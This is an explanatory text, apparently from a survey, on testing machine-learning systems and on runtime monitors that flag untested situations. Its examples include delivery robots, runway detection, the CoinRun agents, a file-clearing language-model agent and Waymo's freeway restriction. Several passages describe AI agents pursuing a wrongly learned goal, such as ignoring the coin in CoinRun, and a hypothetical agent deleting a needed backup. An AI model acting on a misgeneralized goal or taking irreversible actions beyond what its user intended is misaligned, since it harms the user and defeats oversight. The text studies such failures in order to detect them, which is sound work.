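Most modern fuzzers learn from earlier runs and favor inputs similar to those that reached new code, so the distribution of inputs keeps changing. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that this makes the standard estimates of residual risk substantially too low. An engineer who relies on them may stop after orders of magnitude less testing than the desired level of risk requires. Other researchers have suggested that the bias becomes negligible once the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test that claim, partly on artificial programs whose amount of reachable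 code is known.

A trained system can also fail in familiar situations, so the share of unseen situations isn't an upper limit on its failure rate. A self-driving car that meets a new type of situation in 1.2% of drives may still misjudge an ordinary left turn.

### Neuron coverage and surprise

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing conditions by measuring activity inside the system. A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number. *Neuron coverage*, which the DeepXplore project introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea is that an inactive neuron, like an unexecuted line of code, may hide a fault. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than fifteen variants. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that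 the tests reach. Others count neurons whose output goes beyond the range seen in training.

*Surprise* measures compare the network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data. The further apart they are, the more surprising the input. To get a coverage score, the tester sets lower and upper limits on surprise, divides the range between them into intervals, and counts the intervals that contain at least one test. A good score requires both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers can use similar measures to monitor a system after release.

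Researchers have disagreed for years about how these scores relate to actual faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies that found no consistent relationship between higher coverage and better models. One of these studies, by Harel-Canada and colleagues, found that raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and reduce the number of faults found.

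Kim and colleagues also examine NLC, a leading newer measure based on how much the neurons' outputs vary, and show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger test suite still includes the first two tests. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same set of pictures 20 times, the lowest score was as much as 10.42% below the highest. A developer therefore can't use a measure like this to decide when to stop testing.

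Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either harmless variations, such as typos that left the answer unchanged, or similar small changes that made the model answer wrongly. A measure that detects faults should rise much more in the second case. In BERT-type models, the share of neurons with outputs beyond the range seen in training rose by 19.3 percentage points with the harmless variations and by 19.8 with the harmful ones. The difference averaged about 0.3 points over all the measures and settings, so most of the increase came simply from adding new inputs.

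The measures were better at detecting variety. Their scores were higher for more widely spread inputs in 26 of 33 settings, and for more evenly balanced categories in 30. Using them to guide the search for new tests produced only 3% to 5% more inputs that caused the model to make errors. Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures can help assess simple diversity but are largely ineffective for finding errors, and that the computation they require is a further drawback for large models.

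This evidence is fairly convincing for inputs that someone has altered to fool a network, which is how most studies define a fault. Kim and colleagues recommend that studies also use real developer mistakes, such as errors in the training code, or artificial versions of them. Until such studies exist, a low neuron coverage score may be a reason to look for more varied tests, but a high score is poor evidence that the tests would reveal a fault.

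### Conditions that nobody recorded

Combinatorial coverage and the Good–Turing estimate both rely on someone having chosen the right conditions to record. Suppose the delivery robot's designer records only whether a map has grass and whether the clean route is long or short. A thousand random dry maps will probably include all four combinations many times. Combinatorial coverage is then 100%, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. A map with a puddle doesn't count as a new type, because the record has no column for water.

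Recording more detail doesn't always help. If the designer also records the exact time of each run, every run becomes its own type and the estimate rises to 100%. A useful classification separates situations that call for different behavior and ignores other differences, but the designer has to choose one before knowing which differences matter.

If the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in situations with identical descriptions, the descriptions may be missing a condition that affects the result, and the designer should look for it. Wiesbrock similarly uses the assumption that a system performs uniformly within each type to decide when to stop dividing the types. But inconsistent results can't reveal the effect of wet floors if every test took place on a dry floor.

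A program can also find the conditions. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola and co-authors in which a neural network learns the main features of the inputs, and the tester then measures combinatorial coverage of those features. This score correlates strongly with fault detection, so the method may be more promising than counting active neurons. But the features still come from the available data, and nothing in data from dry floors would lead a network to learn a feature for wet ones.

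The designer can at least make the omission easy to correct later by keeping the original maps and sensor recordings as well as the table of conditions. Once somebody thinks of wet floors, they can search the old recordings and find that none of the thousand tests included a wet floor.

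## Detecting deployment states outside the tested situations

Someone can learn from the robot's old recordings that no test included a wet floor, but only if they think to look for water. A *runtime monitor* checks each new situation while the system is in use and raises an alarm when the tests may give no reason to trust the system there. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes monitoring as an extension of testing, because tests can't cover every possible scenario.

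### How a runtime monitor works

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that measures how much light the floor reflects. A simple monitor could work like this:

| Part | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Observation | the sensor's reading for the next cell |
| Reference | the readings from the test maps, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 |
| Score | the distance from the average, in standard deviations |
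| Threshold | 3 |
| Response | wait and call the designer |

A puddle with a reading of 58 scores (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6, so the robot waits in front of it, even if nobody has considered water. A puddle with a reading of 50 scores only 2, and the robot drives on. Lowering the threshold to just under 2 would catch that puddle too, but would also cause more false alarms. If the readings for dry floors follow a bell curve, a robot that checks 1,000 dry cells a day will stop unnecessarily about three times with a threshold of 3, and about 46 times with a threshold of 2.

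Monitors for neural networks usually compare new inputs with a reference built from the training data. A developer who wants to find untested situations should build the reference from the test record instead, because a system can train on a situation without anyone checking what it does there. The reference should also leave out cases where the system failed. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tried leaving out failures with image classifiers, building the reference only from training images that the classifier got right. On average, the monitor then caught 77% of the classifier's errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct.

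### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first enforces the operational design domain, the second checks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third checks for signs that the network is making a mistake.

| Monitor | What it observes | Reference | When it raises an alarm |
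|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | the aircraft's position and orientation | six declared ranges, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10° | a value is out of range |
| Unfamiliar inputs | the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges | the distribution of each property in the training pictures | a property has an extreme value |
| Likely errors | activity in the network's last layer before the output | boxes around the activity that accompanied correct detections in training | the activity falls outside the boxes |

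The declared conditions also included clear daylight and good weather, but the pictures came with no weather data, so the first monitor couldn't check this. The second monitor is an example of *out-of-distribution detection*, the search for inputs unlike the training or test data by some stated measure.

The researchers trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. It made a mistake on 20.2% of them, for example by missing the runway or marking its position too inaccurately. The first three columns below give percentages of all the test pictures:

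| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Likely errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly as many errors as their separate totals combined. But rejecting pictures at random would be right 20.2% of the time, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The three together rejected 40.8% of the pictures, catching errors in 9.7% of the full set. Rejecting as many at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. Comparison with chance is a slightly unfair test of the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the declared conditions whether or not the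 network works correctly outside them. Still, the researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected many more pictures when the researchers corrupted them. With mild noise, the network made mistakes on 31.9% of pictures, and the monitor caught all of these mistakes, but only by rejecting almost every picture. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network made mistakes on 38.6% of pictures, and the monitor caught only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges. The monitor for likely errors did poorly on most corrupted pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the network made mistakes on 81.6% of pictures, and this monitor caught 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. Dario and colleagues point out that corruption also disturbs the network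 activity this monitor relies on, and they recommend filtering out strange inputs before the network runs.

### Why unfamiliarity is the wrong target on its own

Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection has the wrong target, because it checks whether an input resembles the training data, while safety depends on whether the system's output is wrong. To test how much a perfect detector would help, they simulated one, which was possible because they knew which pictures were unusual. They paired each of three collections of ordinary pictures with nine sets of unusual ones and ran two networks on every pairing, for 54 scenarios. The unusual pictures showed unknown kinds of objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes that an attacker might make.

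Unknown objects are the best case for such a detector, because none of the network's labels is correct for them. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary pictures. For the other types, it missed more errors and rejected many correct outputs.

Results in deployment could be much worse, because unusual inputs are usually rarer there than in a benchmark. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and 50% of unusual ones, and 1% of inputs are unusual. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch only 9% of the errors.

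It's also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unusual. When Guérin and colleagues raised the brightness of a set of pictures in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A developer could reasonably start counting the pictures as unusual at any of these steps. Guérin and colleagues recommend evaluating monitors by the errors they catch, which is easy to do with labeled data and changes which monitors look best.

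*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more selective check. Its monitor checks the network for the internal features that the output stage relies on, and discards the output if they are absent. It could therefore reject an ordinary-looking picture even when the network's answer is confident. But all of these monitors check perception. The delivery robot can perceive a puddle correctly and still drive through it, because its formula gives wet floors no penalty.

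### Flagging states where the specifications disagree

The monitor can detect gaps in a specification more directly by keeping a set of specifications that agree on every test and checking whether they share a best action in each new state. If A(s, θ) is the set of best actions in state s under specification θ, the monitor flags s when no action belongs to A(s, θ) for every θ in the set.

Suppose the designer has tested one map with a puddle, where the robot could take 10 steps with one wet cell or 6 dry steps. The robot stayed dry, as it would have with any wet-floor penalty w, so w is still inert. After deployment, the robot finds a puddle on a short route and can take 4 steps with one wet cell or 6 dry ones. It has seen puddles, short routes and long routes before, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar objects stays silent. But a formula with w = 0 recommends the wet route and one with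 w = 10 recommends the dry one. The two kinds of monitor also differ in other situations:

| New situation | Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Monitor for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly painted walls | alarm | no alarm |
| A puddle on a short route, after tests with puddles only on long ones | no alarm | alarm |
| The first puddle ever, with w among the uncertain weights | alarm | alarm, unless all the formulas prefer the same route |
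| The first puddle ever, with no term for water in any formula | alarm, if a sensor responds to water | no alarm |

The last row is a good reason to use both monitors. One covers the components that the developer knows are uncertain, and the other has some chance of detecting ones that nobody has identified.

The obvious way to compute disagreement is to plan once under each candidate specification, so with 500 candidates, each new situation requires solving 500 planning problems. At the speed of He and Dragan's program for choosing test environments, that would take about four seconds. This is fast enough for a delivery robot choosing a route, but too slow for a car that needs to brake.

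The calculation takes less computation when the reward is a weighted sum and there are only a few routes. The developer then needs only the smallest and largest possible difference in total penalty between two routes. After worlds A and B, the lawn penalty g could be anywhere between 2 and 6. On a map where crossing one grass cell saves 4 steps, the lawn route's total penalty is g − 4 more than the clean route's, which is between −2 and 2. Because the difference could be positive or negative, the monitor raises an alarm. If the lawn saves only 1 step, the difference is between 1 and 5, so the clean route is better under every candidate. Finding each limit is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but the number of routes to compare grows rapidly with the size of the map.

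For neural networks, most of the extra computation can happen during training. A network with several heads trained to make different predictions, as in DivDis, needs little more computation per input than a network with one head. Using separate networks multiplies the computation, and they may all have learned the same wrong goal, as the agents in CoinRun did.

Used literally, the criterion would raise far too many alarms. If w can be any positive number, some value of w justifies even a 50-step detour, so the robot would stop at every puddle it could avoid. The developer therefore has to limit the candidates to plausible values. It also helps if the robot considers how much it could lose by choosing the wrong route. If w is either 0 or 10 and the dry route is one step longer than the wet one, the robot can lose at most 1 point by staying dry and as much as 9 by getting wet. It can take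 the dry route and raise an alarm only when every option could turn out badly.

### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the situations it looks for are rare. Suppose 1% of states lie outside the tested situations, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 states, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 outside states and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of correct alarms is

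90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

Catching all 100 outside states would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%.

Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely on any given trip. If a robot checks 50 ordinary states per trip, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm per trip if the checks are independent. But neighboring states resemble each other, so false alarms would tend to cluster in fewer trips. The developer could require several alarms in a row, but then the robot would react later.

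People who get too many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) list this alert fatigue among the main difficulties practitioners report, and attribute it partly to badly chosen thresholds. They recommend giving the monitor information about the wider system. In their example, younger users suddenly visit a website less often. The cause could be a harmless marketing campaign aimed at older customers, a competitor's sale that has really changed people's behavior, or a fault in the data. Visit counts alone can't distinguish these causes, but a calendar of marketing campaigns and a log of data errors might.

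### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to detecting an untested state is to stop. This suits a robot in an empty corridor, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that stopping can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. It recommends moving to whichever state is least risky for that task.

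The system can also fall back on another method, such as a simpler program or a human driver. This works only if the fallback doesn't share the problem, since a backup program with the same cost formula would drive through the same puddle.

The two remaining options are to act cautiously, for instance by planning for the worst case, and to ask a person. World C allows a rough comparison. If w is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the wet route has an average cost of 9, and the cautious dry route always has a cost of 10. A robot that asks first takes the wet route at a cost of 4 when w = 0 and the dry route at a cost of 10 when w = 10, for an average of 7. Asking is worthwhile if the question adds a cost of less than 2 steps.

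That holds only for a correct alarm, because the answer to a false one changes nothing. If only 15% of alarms are correct and each correct one is worth 2 steps, the average question is worth 0.3 steps. A designer who penalizes the robot one step for each interruption would then prefer that it never ask, unless some puddles could do far more harm. According to the survey, people also can't intervene effectively if the alarm comes too late or they lack the information, time or authority to act.

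### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would correct the agents that learned to run to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level and ignore the coin. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end and trained an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with random coin positions. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

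In one set of experiments, the agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and all of them improved the results, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked after reaching the wall at the far end, where the coin had always been in training, and by then it had usually made the mistake of passing the coin.

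The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels. When 20% of the training steps fell below the threshold, the agent also asked at about 20% of steps in the new levels. This suggests the agent was about as confident overall as in training, although its goal was now wrong.

An anomaly detector that compared either the image or the agent's internal activity with the training levels did better than the measures of uncertainty, especially when it used the internal activity. With that version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

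An agent that asked for help at random significantly outperformed the one that asked when unsure, and roughly matched the one with the anomaly detector. This is probably because random requests also came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. So the study is good evidence that expert help is useful, but it doesn't show that these monitors triggered requests at good moments. Comparing the monitors only with an agent that never asks would not have revealed this.

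Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a separate program, directly on the new levels, to decide when the expert should take over. With this program, the agent and expert together did better than the expert alone. When the program received the image, it called the expert at 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and never otherwise. When it received only the agent's internal activity, it called the expert mainly near ledges and less often when a coin was in view. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin at all.

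A monitor that detects when two possible goals require different actions would suit this problem, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" require the same actions in every training level but different ones when the coin requires a detour. The monitor would have to find the coin in the image, since it probably couldn't locate it from the agent's internal activity.

### Disagreement in language model agents

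The same criterion could apply to a language model that uses tools. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear old files out of a folder, and the developer has tested this instruction only on folders of temporary files. It could mean deleting everything older than a month, or only the old files that nobody needs. Both readings produce the same result in every test, but they differ on a folder that contains a two-year-old backup. Before the agent deletes anything, a monitor could use a model to predict what each reading recommends, and pause the agent if the recommendations differ. Each reading adds a model call, so it would make sense to check only actions that are hard to undo.

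Asking the same model several times what to do would be a weaker check, because a model can give the same wrong reading every time, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs. A monitor should therefore list the alternative readings, though it will still miss any that nobody has proposed.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

In November 2026, Waymo responded to repeated failures by withdrawing its driverless taxis from a whole category of situations, freeway driving. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused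 its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

Construction zones were already a known hazard. Waymo had recalled 3,871 driving systems in June after similar incidents in April and May, according to NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

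The difference matters for choosing a monitor. If a car doesn't recognize a closure, a monitor that relies on the same perception may miss it too. If the car recognizes the closure but gives it too little weight, comparing the actions it would take under different hazard rankings might reveal the error. It isn't clear which explanation, if either, applies to the autumn incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) cites only "unusual circumstances" and says Waymo is still working on a remedy. Calculating a failure rate from the eleven incidents would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

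Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause, because a car needs only its position on the map to obey the rule. But it also rules out every freeway trip, including those without a closure. Before lifting the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can observe how the cars handle closures while a person can still take over.
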